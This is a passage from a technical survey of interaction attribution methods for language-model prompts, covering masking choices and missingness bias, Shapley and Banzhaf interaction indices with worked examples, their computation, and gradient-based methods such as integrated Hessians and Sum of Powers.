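$$P(y \mid x \text{ without } i) = \sum_{w} P(y \mid x \text{ with } w \text{ at } i)\; P(w \text{ at } i \mid \text{the other tokens}).$$

A language model predicts only forward, so the researchers derive the second factor from Bayes' rule. The weight of $w$ is proportional to its probability after the earlier tokens, multiplied by the probability of the later tokens once $w$ is in place. The attribution score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability with the real token to this average.

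The average includes the original token, so a predictable token can score low even when replacing it would greatly change the response's probability. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with "not" and 0.1 with any other word. If "not" has a weight of 0.2 given the rest of the sentence, the average is 0.24 and the score is $\log(0.8/0.24) = 1.2$. If its weight is 0.9, the average is 0.73 and the score is only 0.09, although replacing "not" lowers the response's probability by the same amount in both cases. The score measures what the token adds to the information in the other tokens.

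This definition keeps most of the probability on plausible text and has no settings to adjust, but it requires running the model once for every token in its vocabulary, for each position in the prompt. Removing a pair of tokens would require a run for every combination of two replacements, which is ten billion runs for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The researchers suggest summing over only the most probable replacements. An interaction method would have to do this or sample replacements at random.

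### Broken prompts

Removing a single word damages a prompt only mildly, but interaction formulas also need outputs for prompts with most of their tokens missing, such as "Reply only contains green" from the earlier instruction about a list of colours. Web pages contain few sentences like this, and instruction tuning mostly uses complete requests. The model may ask for clarification or continue the fragment, so its output reflects how it handles damaged text as well as the effect of the missing information.

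Placeholders do not solve this problem for ordinary language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat a padding token or a zero embedding as missing information. Diffusion language models do have a trained mask, because they learn by filling in masked positions, but that mask is not neutral. In *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025), researchers appended 50 extra mask tokens to prompts for several diffusion models and found that the predicted answer was markedly more sensitive to those masks than to ordinary tokens. This may be because a mask marks a place for the model to fill.

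In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study the resulting errors, which they call missingness bias. They compare how often a model gives each answer on masked inputs and on complete inputs. In one example, a classifier that correctly detected a brain tumour switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour was still visible. The bias depended strongly on how much of the input was masked.

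That dependence matters for interactions. Suppose masking $k$ tokens adds a bias $b(k)$ to the log-odds, whichever tokens they are. With the rest of the prompt in place, every pairwise interaction then contains the term

$$b(0) - 2b(1) + b(2).$$

A bias that grows by the same amount with each mask cancels out of the interaction score, although it would still distort leave-one-out scores. If the bias grows unequally, such as 0 for no masks, 0.1 for one and 0.4 for two, every pair gains a false interaction of 0.2, so even two words unrelated to the response would appear to work together. Measuring a few pairs of obviously irrelevant words is an easy way to check for this problem.

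Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the model, by adjusting its output scores $z$ to $Wz + b$. They choose the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ so that predictions on masked inputs match the prediction on the complete input. The correction worked better when they fitted $W$ and $b$ separately for each level of masking, including for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". For interactions, the separate fits should matter most, because a constant added to all four outputs cancels.

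The correction pushes the model toward its original answer even when the masked words contained the evidence for that answer, so some of what it removes could be a real effect of missing information.

### How much the mask changes the results

Baniecki and colleagues directly compared masking methods, though on two CLIP-type encoders, which measure how well a text matches an image, rather than on language models. Each test image was made up of four pictures. The score was the share of interaction strength that linked each object's name to the part of the image showing that object. They removed words by deleting them, by blocking attention, and by substituting a filler, which was the word "none" for one encoder and an unknown-word token for the other. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, and changing the removal method never changed a score by more than 0.05.

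This result is encouraging, but the test was easy for masking. Each text listed one to four objects, and removing a name leaves a shorter list that still makes sense. No word reversed the meaning of another, as "not" does. The score also averages over many images, so it can stay stable while individual interactions change. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on their Gemma language models, and they note that each masking method measures something different.

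In language models, the choice of placeholder can easily confound the comparison of interest. Qin and colleagues replaced words with an unknown-word token if the model had a suitable one, and with a padding token otherwise. They say this avoids unnatural inputs, but the tokens differ considerably between models. Llama 2 received the unknown-word token, while most of the Qwen models received the token that also marks the end of a text, which could lead them to treat the earlier words as part of a separate document.

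The placeholder varies even within the Qwen3 series. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models received an image-padding token, while the smaller models and the 32-billion-parameter model received the end-of-text token. Differences between model sizes in that series may therefore partly reflect the change of placeholder. Repeating the calculation with deletion or blocked attention would show which differences depend on the mask.

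### Pieces, words and phrases

The choice of units, so far tokens or words, affects interactions as much as the choice of mask does. Gemma 3 splits "summarize" into "summar" and "ize". Baniecki and colleagues list this pair among the notable interactions in their prompts, alongside "false" and "positive". Masking either piece of "summarize" destroys the word, so we would expect a strong interaction. It shows that the model processes the pieces as one word, which is much less interesting than a link between two words with separate meanings.

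Merging the pieces into one unit makes their interaction disappear from the list. If $i$ and $j$ become a single unit $u$, the Möbius coefficients become

$$m(u) = m(i) + m(j) + m(ij), \qquad m(uk) = m(ik) + m(jk) + m(ijk)$$

for any other token $k$. Treating "not bad" as one unit gives it a coefficient of $-1 - 3 + 5 = +1$ and no internal interaction. In the list of colours, treating "red" and "green" as one unit turns the three-way interaction of 6 into a pairwise interaction of 6 with "blue". The order of an interaction therefore has no fixed meaning until one knows the units.

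Models also split words differently. Qin and colleagues use whole words because Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens while Qwen3-8B treats it as one. A comparison based on tokens would find an interaction inside the word for Llama-2-7B that it could not find for Qwen3-8B.

How a string is split into tokens can also affect the model's behaviour. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models assign significantly more probability to a string of characters when it is a single token than when it is split, though most of the experiments used fairly small models and only English. Splitting affects the output score too, because two answers that look equally simple to a reader may contain different numbers of tokens.

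Shilpika and colleagues tested a prompt that began with the label "Passage", followed by a text about the Cassini space probe and a question about its launch date. The models split the label into "Pass" and "age", and it scored lower than the unsplit label "Question". In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, "age" had a negative score, meaning that other tokens in its place, such as "entence" from "Sentence", made the original response more probable. Changing the whole label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer, and so did replacing only "age", which gave the nonsense word "Passentence". A word-level analysis would not have shown that replacing the second piece was enough.

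Units larger than a token have practical advantages. Grouping thirty tokens into six phrases leaves only 64 subsets to test. Removing a complete phrase is also less likely to leave a broken sentence. In the medical prompts of Naudot and colleagues, for example, removing a symptom gives a shorter list. Vitale and colleagues divide programming prompts into parts such as the task description and a rule about upper and lower case, because developers think about prompts that way. They also describe SyntaxSHAP, which groups words according to the grammar of the sentence.

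In a survey, 37 professionals found explanations based on the larger parts meaningful. This is evidence that such explanations are useful to readers, but it does not show that the model combines words in the same groups. A single score for "do not use recursion" cannot show whether the model took account of the "not". Small units are better for questions about negation, and larger ones are better for questions about which instruction a model followed.

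### What stays in the prompt

Most studies mask only part of what the model reads. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, replaces question tokens with padding but leaves the chat template alone. It also keeps the generated tokens fixed, because they are the reasoning to be explained. Qin and colleagues mask words in the question and the answer options but always keep labels such as "Answer:". To save computation on open-ended tasks, they also leave uninformative words such as "the" unmasked or merge related words into phrases.

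Keeping the template makes sense because a prompt without the marker for the assistant's turn may not produce an answer. But the interactions depend on this fixed text, which is part of the background. Qin and colleagues give the example of a question asking which of four animals does not lay eggs. They made small formatting changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and measured the interactions again on a scale where the largest has a size of 1. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which combines the negation with the correct answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

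## Turning many interactions into one score per pair

A prompt of 30 tokens has more than a billion Möbius coefficients but only 435 pairs. To get a readable explanation, researchers use an interaction index, a rule that condenses the coefficients into scores for single tokens and pairs, and sometimes for slightly larger sets. Indices differ mainly in how they treat the coefficients of sets too large to get their own score.

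The instruction "Reply YES only if the list contains red, green and blue" is a good test case because its only non-zero coefficient is the three-way interaction, which equals 6. An index limited to pairs must either omit the 6 or assign it to sets that did not produce it.

### Averaging over backgrounds

All the indices below satisfy three axioms. Linearity means that if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores. Symmetry means that two tokens with the same effect in every context get the same scores. The dummy axiom means that a token that never changes the output has zero interaction with every other token. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) explain in *SHAP-IQ* that any such index is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets. For a pair, these derivatives are the differences $\Delta_{ij}v(T)$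 with different backgrounds $T$.

For pair scores, the weights have a simple interpretation, which follows from integral formulas in *Faith-Shap*. Keep each of the other tokens with probability $x$, measure the pairwise difference, and average over many random backgrounds. The indices differ in how they choose $x$. A larger set $T$ contributes to the pair's difference only when all of its other $|T|-2$ tokens are in the background, which has probability $x^{|T|-2}$. The average of that probability is the share of $m(T)$ that the pair receives:

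| Index | Choice of $x$ | Share of $m(T)$, with $t = \lvert T\rvert$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | $t=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction, n-Shapley (order 2) | all values equally likely | $1/(t-1)$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Banzhaf interaction, Faith-Banzhaf | always 1/2 | $1/2^{t-2}$ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/256 |
| Shapley-Taylor | mostly low, density $2(1-x)$ | $2/(t(t-1))$ | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/45 |
| Faith-Shap | mostly near 1/2, density $6x(1-x)$ | $6/(t(t+1))$ | 1/2 | 3/10 | 3/55 |

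A pair's own coefficient counts in full in every row.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For a set $S$ of any size, it is

$$I^{\text{Shapley}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

For a single token, this is the ordinary Shapley value. The recursive axiom extends it to pairs by defining the interaction of two tokens as the first token's Shapley value when the second is always present, minus its Shapley value when the second is always absent. If "green" is present, "red" and "blue" share the 6 equally, so "red" has a Shapley value of 3. If "green" is absent, "red" has a value of 0. The interaction of "red" and "green" is therefore 3, and the other two pairs have the same value.

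The Banzhaf interaction index gives every background the same weight:

$$I^{\text{Banzhaf}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}.$$

It also gives each pair of colours 3. Its distinguishing axiom, generalized 2-efficiency, concerns merging tokens. If two tokens become one unit, the unit's interaction with a third token must equal the sum of the two original interactions. Merging "red" and "green" leaves a pairwise interaction of 6 with "blue", which is 3 + 3. This is useful for text because tokenizers often split a word in two, and the split should not change the word's total interaction with another token. The Shapley interaction index satisfies the axiom for three colours but not for four. With four, each pair gets a third of the four-way coefficient, so a merged pair should get two thirds of it with each of the other colours, but it gets half.

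Neither index divides up the total effect of the prompt. The Shapley values of the three colours are 2 each and already add up to 6. Adding three pair scores of 3 brings the total to 15.

### Making the scores add up

The requirement that all the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ is called efficiency. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, achieve it by correcting the Shapley interaction index. Their n-Shapley values have a maximum order, written $k$ here because $n$ is already the number of tokens:

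$$I^{(k)}(S) = \sum_{\substack{K \subseteq N\setminus S \\ |K| \le k-|S|}} B_{|K|}\; I^{\text{Shapley}}(S \cup K).$$

The $B$s are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin 1, −1/2, 1/6 and are exactly the coefficients that make the total come out right. At order 2, pairs keep their Shapley interaction scores, and each token loses half of every pair score it takes part in. In Möbius form, the token's score is

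$$I^{(2)}(i) = m(i) - \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \ge 3} \Bigl(\frac12 - \frac1{|T|}\Bigr)\, m(T).$$

"Red" has a Shapley value of 2. Subtracting half of 3 for each of the two pairs that include it leaves −1. The three pairs now sum to 9 and the three tokens to −3, for a total of 6.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, make efficiency an axiom from the start. Since many indices satisfy it together with the three basic axioms, they add the interaction distribution axiom. It applies to a value function whose only non-zero coefficient belongs to one set $T$. Smaller sets inside $T$ must then get a score of zero unless they have the maximum size. At order 2 the resulting scores are

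$$I^{\text{Taylor}}(i) = m(i), \qquad I^{\text{Taylor}}(ij) = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}.$$

Each token's score is only its own coefficient, and a larger set's coefficient is divided equally among the pairs inside it. In the colour example, the tokens get 0 and the pairs get 2. Baniecki and colleagues describe this step as projecting higher-order interactions onto pairs. Their directed version splits each pair score in two.

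### Fitting a formula to the masked prompts

*Faith-Shap* starts from the idea that the scores should predict the model's output. Add up the scores of all the tokens and pairs left in a masked prompt, and the total should be close to $v$. With a score $E_T$ for every set $T$ of at most two tokens, the index minimizes

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le 2} E_T\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

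The fit has to be exact for the full prompt and for the fully masked one, which guarantees efficiency. Among indices that come from such a weighted fit, this is the only one that also satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. At order 2, its general formula simplifies to

$$I^{\text{Faith}}(i) = m(i) - \sum_{\substack{T \ni i\\ |T| \ge 3}} \frac{2(|T|-2)}{|T|(|T|+1)}\, m(T), \qquad I^{\text{Faith}}(ij) = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{6\, m(T)}{|T|(|T|+1)}.$$

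Each colour gets −1 and each pair gets 3. These match the n-Shapley values, but the values differ for sets of four, as the table of shares shows.

Faith-Banzhaf weights all $2^n$ masked prompts equally and drops the two exact constraints. It replaces efficiency with the merging axiom. Its pair scores at order 2 equal the Banzhaf interactions, and its token scores are

$$I^{\text{FB}}(i) = m(i) - \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \ge 3} \frac{|T|-2}{2^{|T|-1}}\, m(T).$$

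Because the fit no longer has to match the output for the fully masked prompt, it also has a constant term, which is 0.75 in the colour example.

| Index | Each token | Each pair | Tokens and pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
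| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | −1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

### A pair score without a pairwise effect

All six indices give "red" and "green" a positive interaction, although the two words have no joint effect unless "blue" is also present. A non-zero pair score therefore does not necessarily mean that the pair has an effect of its own.

A second imaginary model adds 2 to the score for every pair of colours in the list and has no three-way interaction. With all three colours present, its score is also 6. Shapley-Taylor gives both models the same explanation, 0 for each token and 2 for each pair, even though masking "blue" drops the first model's score to 0 and the second's to 2. Faith-Shap gives them different explanations: −1 for each token and 3 for each pair in the first model, and 0 and 2 in the second. But it would give the first model the same explanation as a third model, in which each colour actually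 lowers the score by 1 and each pair raises it by 3.

Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that scores of the maximum order absorb the interactions above it. Raising the maximum order reduces the problem but produces a longer explanation. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the Möbius coefficients when there are no interactions above the maximum order. So if two of them disagree on the same outputs, larger interactions must be present. This check takes little computation, but agreement doesn't rule out larger interactions, because n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap also agree on the three colours.

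A pair score of zero can be just as misleading. Suppose a prompt contains three hints and the model answers correctly if it sees at least two. Let $v$ be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a Möbius coefficient of 1 and the three-way coefficient is −2, so the Shapley interaction of every pair is $1 - 2/2 = 0$. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this majority function to argue against the Shapley interaction index, since Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. The same objection applies to Faith-Shap and both Banzhaf indices, whose pair scores are also zero here. The zero is still a correct average, because two hints have an interaction of +1 when the third is masked and −1 when it is present.

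### Choosing an index

Efficiency lets a reader treat each score as a share of the whole effect, because the scores add up to it exactly. Without efficiency, the scores can add up to more than the effect. If an effect of 1 requires ten tokens, the Shapley interaction index gives each of the 45 pairs 1/9, for a total of 5, and the total grows with the number of tokens required. Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 1 however many tokens are involved. In the colour example, three indices total 6 but produce two different sets of scores, so efficiency alone does not determine how to divide the credit. Efficiency can also lead to odd scores for single tokens. If each colour also raised the output by 1 on its own, n-Shapley and Faith-Shap would give every colour a score of $1 - 1 = 0$.

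Shapley-Taylor avoids that by leaving single-token scores unchanged, but it measures them in a prompt where every other token is masked. *Faith-Shap* illustrates the problem with 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Shapley-Taylor gives every person 0, because nobody can do the task alone. It then has to give every pair +0.1 to reach the right total, so the pair scores have the wrong sign. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the values used to build the example. This problem matters more for language models than for teams, because a prompt with only one visible word hardly works as a prompt.

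The case for Faith-Shap is that its scores predict outputs well. This table shows what each formula predicts for the colour condition:

| Colours kept | Actual $v$ | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| one | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
| two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| three | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.25 |

Over all eight masked prompts, the squared errors add up to 12 for Shapley-Taylor, 6 for Faith-Shap and 4.5 for Faith-Banzhaf. But the best formula without a three-way term still gives the wrong value for every prompt with one or two colours, and its −1 assigns a harmful effect to words that have none. The best fit also depends on how the masked prompts are weighted. For a prompt of 30 tokens, Faith-Shap gives the prompts with a single token left almost eight times the total weight of those with 15 left, so its fit favours some of the least natural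 text.

Banzhaf scores are the least sensitive to noise because their equal weights spread it over the largest number of outputs. Suppose we have all 1,024 outputs for a ten-token prompt, each with an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in a pair score is then about $0.13\sigma$ for the Banzhaf indices, $0.21\sigma$ for Faith-Shap, $0.34\sigma$ for the Shapley interaction index and $0.43\sigma$ for Shapley-Taylor. A pair's Möbius coefficient has an error of $2\sigma$.

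The drawback is that most of those outputs come from prompts with about half their tokens missing. In a 30-token prompt, the pairwise difference with all other tokens present gets a weight of 1/29 in the Shapley interaction score, 1/155 in the Faith-Shap score and 1/435 in the Shapley-Taylor score. In the Banzhaf score, its weight is less than one part in 200 million. These indices are therefore not good substitutes for measuring that difference directly, which takes four runs of the model and shows how two words interact in the prompt as written.

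### Exact computation

For short prompts, the simplest method is to run the model on every masked version and store the results. All the indices are sums over these stored outputs, so comparing them requires no further runs. At 100 runs per second, a 15-word prompt needs 32,768 runs and takes about five and a half minutes. A 20-word prompt needs about a million runs and takes about three hours, and a 25-word prompt needs about 34 million and takes about four days. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) stops exhaustive computation at 25 inputs. For a large language model, about 20 is a sensible limit.

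To reduce the computation for film reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues first used integrated gradients to pick out a few influential words, then computed Shapley-Taylor indices exactly for those. The first step can exclude a word that has a low individual score but matters in combination with others.

Scores can be inaccurate even after running every subset if $v$ is itself an estimate, such as an average over random replacements for the masked tokens. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which contain a single interaction of a chosen order. With too few samples per output, false interactions appeared at lower orders. For a three-way interaction, these disappeared as the number of samples grew. A seven-way interaction was detectable, but its size remained imprecise even with a million samples.

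### Sampling

Longer prompts require sampling. The older method puts the tokens in random order and measures a pair's discrete derivative with the preceding tokens as the background. For the Shapley interaction index, each ordering of 30 tokens covers only the 29 adjacent pairs. For Shapley-Taylor, the same ordering covers all 435 pairs but requires several outputs for each pair.

SHAP-IQ makes every run count toward every score. Fumagalli and colleagues rearrange the index so that the outputs no longer depend on which pair is being scored. For a pair,

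$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|T \cap \{i,j\}|}\; w\bigl(|T \setminus \{i,j\}|\bigr)\,\bigl[v(T) - v(\emptyset)\bigr].$$

An output counts positively if the masked prompt contains both tokens or neither, and negatively if it contains just one. The weight $w$ depends on the index and on how many other tokens are present. The program draws random subsets, divides each term by the probability of drawing that subset, and averages. It can run all of the smallest and largest subsets instead of sampling them, because there are so few. For 30 tokens, only 62 prompts have at most one token masked or at most one token left.

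The estimates are unbiased, and with $K$ samples the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sigma^2/(K\varepsilon^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of a single sampled term. Halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. The method works for any index that satisfies the three basic axioms. The estimated scores still add up exactly for n-Shapley values and Shapley-Taylor, but not for Faith-Shap.

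SHAP-IQ's weakness is its variance. Thies and colleagues show that the variance grows with the square of the outputs' size, even if the interactions are small. When all subset sizes are equally likely to be drawn, their bound on the variance for a pair grows in proportion to $n$ for the Shapley interaction index, but only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for the Banzhaf version. Going from 10 tokens to 40 therefore multiplies the Shapley bound by four and the Banzhaf bound by two.

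Regression often needs fewer runs. *Faith-Shap* fits its formula to a random sample of masked prompts, estimating 121 numbers for a 15-word prompt. On 50 film reviews of that length, with a BERT classifier, it took 887 runs to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. Shapley-Taylor took 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. Those two used the older random-order method, so the gap reflects the estimators as well as the indices. In a separate demonstration with 4,000 sampled prompts per review, "Never" and "forgot" had an interaction of +0.818 in "I have Never forgot this movie", although each word's own score was negative.

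Thies and colleagues combine the two approaches in ProxySHAP. They fit a set of decision trees to the sampled outputs and calculate the index exactly for the trees. They then use SHAP-IQ to estimate the index for the trees' errors, which are smaller and so add less noise. ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier methods across 54 datasets, including one of film reviews with 14 inputs each. The correction step helps mainly with fewer than 30 inputs. Beyond that, its noise can outweigh the errors it removes. The experiments use shapiq, an open-source Python library for Shapley interactions that extends the widely used shap package.

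## Gradient methods and directed influence between tokens

The methods described so far find interactions by masking tokens and running the model again, which takes more compute as prompts grow. Gradients can also reveal interactions, because a second derivative measures how the effect of changing one token's embedding depends on another's. Some gradient-based methods give each pair of tokens two scores, one for each direction. These scores are easy to misread as evidence that one token acts on the other.

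### Second derivatives

In the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, each input is a number standing in for a token. The inputs are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and both have a baseline of zero. The output is 10 with both inputs, 1 with only $x_1$, and 0 with only $x_2$ or neither. The interaction is therefore $10 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 9$, which is the value of the term $x_1x_2^2$.

The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $1 + x_2^2$. This slope depends on $x_2$, and a further derivative measures how strongly:

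$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = 2x_2.$$

If the inputs did not interact, as in $x_1 + x_2^2$, this mixed second derivative would be zero everywhere. The matrix of all second derivatives is the Hessian.

Adding up the mixed derivative over the whole rectangle between the baseline and the input gives exactly the interaction from the four outputs:

$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^3 2b\;db\,da = 9.$$

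The derivative at a single point can be misleading. At the input it is 6, and multiplying it by the distances from the baseline, 1 and 3, gives 18, which is twice the correct interaction.

The Hessian can also miss an interaction completely. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, consider a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the high and low outputs are 1 and 0, the interaction is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$. But the output is flat around all four combinations of inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each. Integrated gradients do not reveal the interaction either, because both inputs get a score of zero when both are on, just as when both are off.

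Many networks contain ReLU units, which return positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Their output consists of linear pieces joined at sharp bends, so the second derivatives are zero on every piece. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either is 0. The interaction is 1, but all the curvature is at the bend. Without retraining the network, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, which rounds off the bend and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. DistilBERT and many other language models use the GELU function, which is already smooth.

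A token's embedding contains many numbers, so the interaction between two tokens involves every pairing of a number from one embedding with a number from the other. For thirty tokens with 2,000 numbers each, the Hessian has 3.6 billion entries. But software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without constructing the matrix. One such product, taken with token $i$'s embedding, is enough to compare that token with all the others at a given point.

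### Integrated gradients applied twice

The integrated-gradients score of an input is itself a function with derivatives. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply integrated gradients a second time, to the score of input $i$, and use the share that goes to input $j$. They call the result integrated Hessians. For two different inputs it equals

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\;\frac{\partial^2 F\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

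The scores $\Gamma_{ij}$ for a fixed $i$ add up to that input's integrated-gradients score, and all the scores together add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Since $\Gamma_{ij}$ equals $\Gamma_{ji}$, the total for a pair is $2\Gamma_{ij}$. $\Gamma_{ii}$ has an extra first-derivative term and is meant to represent the input's own effect.

The variables $\alpha$ and $\beta$ appear in the integral only as a product, $u = \alpha\beta$, so it simplifies to

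$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1 (-u\ln u)\;\frac{\partial^2 F\bigl(x' + u(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,du.$$

The weight $-u \ln u$ is zero at the baseline and at the input, and largest at $u \approx 0.37$, so Integrated Hessians give no weight to the curvature at the actual prompt. With a baseline of zero, the most heavily weighted point has every embedding at about 37 percent of its normal size, which does not correspond to any text.

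The method can still give sensible results. Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". A fine-tuned DistilBERT model correctly classified the review as positive, with 98.2 percent confidence, and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative, with 97.6 percent confidence. Its interactions were mostly negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". These differences may explain why only DistilBERT handled the negation.

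### Leakage

Integrated Hessians do not cleanly separate interactions from the effects of single inputs. An example is the function $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, where $I = x_1x_2^2$ is the interaction term.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, show that integrated gradients divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. In $I$, the exponent of $x_1$ is 1 and that of $x_2$ is 2, so the first application gives

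$$\text{IG}_1 = x_1 + \tfrac13 I, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \tfrac23 I.$$

The second application divides each of these shares again in the same ratio. Of the $\frac13 I$ that went to $x_1$, a third stays with $x_1$ and two thirds go to the pair. Of the $\frac23 I$ that went to $x_2$, a third goes to the pair and two thirds stay with $x_2$. The result is

$$\Gamma_{11} = x_1 + \tfrac19 I, \qquad \Gamma_{12} = \Gamma_{21} = \tfrac29 I, \qquad \Gamma_{22} = \tfrac49 I.$$

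With $I = 9$, these scores are 1, 2, 2 and 4. The method assigns five ninths of the interaction to the single-input terms, an error called leakage. It gives $x_2$ an individual effect of 4, although changing $x_2$ makes no difference when $x_1$ is absent.

This happens because the second application moves both inputs away from the baseline. The share of the interaction attributed to $x_1$ grows with $x_1$, so part of that share is attributed back to $x_1$ alone. Applying the Shapley value twice has the same problem and assigns a quarter of $I$ to each single-input term.

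No fixed correction can undo the leakage, because the amount depends on the shape of the function. For $x_1x_2$, half of the interaction leaks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use $x_1^{100}x_2$ to compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value. For that function, integrated Hessians would put 98 percent of the interaction into the single-input terms. For the ReLU unit above, with the bend smoothed very slightly, integrated Hessians give about 0.33 to each input and 0.35 to the pair. In all three cases, neither input has any effect alone.

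### Sum of Powers

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn forbid leakage with an axiom. If an effect requires all the inputs in a set, and the set is small enough to have its own score, only that set may receive any of the effect. Their gradient-based Sum of Powers method satisfies this axiom.

For a maximum order of two, the score of a single input is its Möbius coefficient, the change in output when that input alone is present. The score of a pair is the sum of two terms. The first comes from keeping input $i$ at its actual value, calculating its integrated-gradients score with various subsets of the other inputs present, and taking the Shapley value of $j$ in these scores. The second is calculated the same way with $i$ and $j$ exchanged. For $f$, this correctly gives 1 to $x_1$, 0 to $x_2$ and 9 to the pair.

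Sum of Powers divides each interaction of three or more inputs among pairs of those inputs, according to their exponents. For $x_1x_2x_3^2$, with all inputs equal to 1, the pair of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets 1/4 and the other two pairs get 3/8 each. Shapley-Taylor, which uses only outputs with each input present or absent, would give every pair 1/3. Two tokens can therefore have a high Sum of Powers score even if they interact only in combination with a third token.

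Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also repair integrated Hessians more directly, by scoring single and pairwise effects exactly and applying integrated Hessians only to the remaining effects. This method still divides the effects of three inputs among single inputs and pairs. In $x_1x_2x_3$, each single input receives a ninth of the effect and each pair two ninths. They doubt that one best method exists, since different combinations of reasonable axioms lead to different methods.

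### Meta-attributions

Sum of Powers works because it holds one input in place while measuring the influence of another. Baniecki and colleagues apply this idea to any attribution method that can score tokens in a masked prompt. The resulting meta-attribution measures how much token $j$ changes the score of token $i$. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a token $i$ and an attribution method, such as integrated gradients or AttnLRP.
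2. Keep $i$ in the prompt, mask various sets of the other tokens, and record the score of $i$ each time.
3. Treat the recorded scores as a value function for the other $n - 1$ tokens, and calculate the Shapley value of token $j$.

Let $A_i(S)$ be the score of token $i$ when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The meta-attribution from $j$ to $i$ is then

$$M_{j\to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{|S|}}\,\bigl[A_i(S\cup\{i,j\}) - A_i(S\cup\{i\})\bigr].$$

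The token's own effect is $M_{i\to i} = A_i(\{i\})$, its score when every other token is masked. Since Shapley values add up to the whole change in the value function,

$$A_i(N) = M_{i\to i} + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{j\to i}.$$

The meta-attributions therefore divide the original score of token $i$ into the token's own effect and the contributions of the other tokens. If the original score is misleading, its parts will be too.

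With only two inputs there are no other tokens to mask, and the formula reduces to $M_{2\to1} = A_1(\{1,2\}) - A_1(\{1\})$. Using integrated gradients for $f$, the score of $x_1$ is $x_1 + \frac13 I$ when $x_2$ is present and $x_1$ when it is absent. The score of $x_2$ is $\frac23 I$ when $x_1$ is present and zero otherwise. This gives

$$M_{1\to1} = x_1,\qquad M_{2\to2} = 0,\qquad M_{2\to1} = \tfrac13 I,\qquad M_{1\to2} = \tfrac23 I.$$

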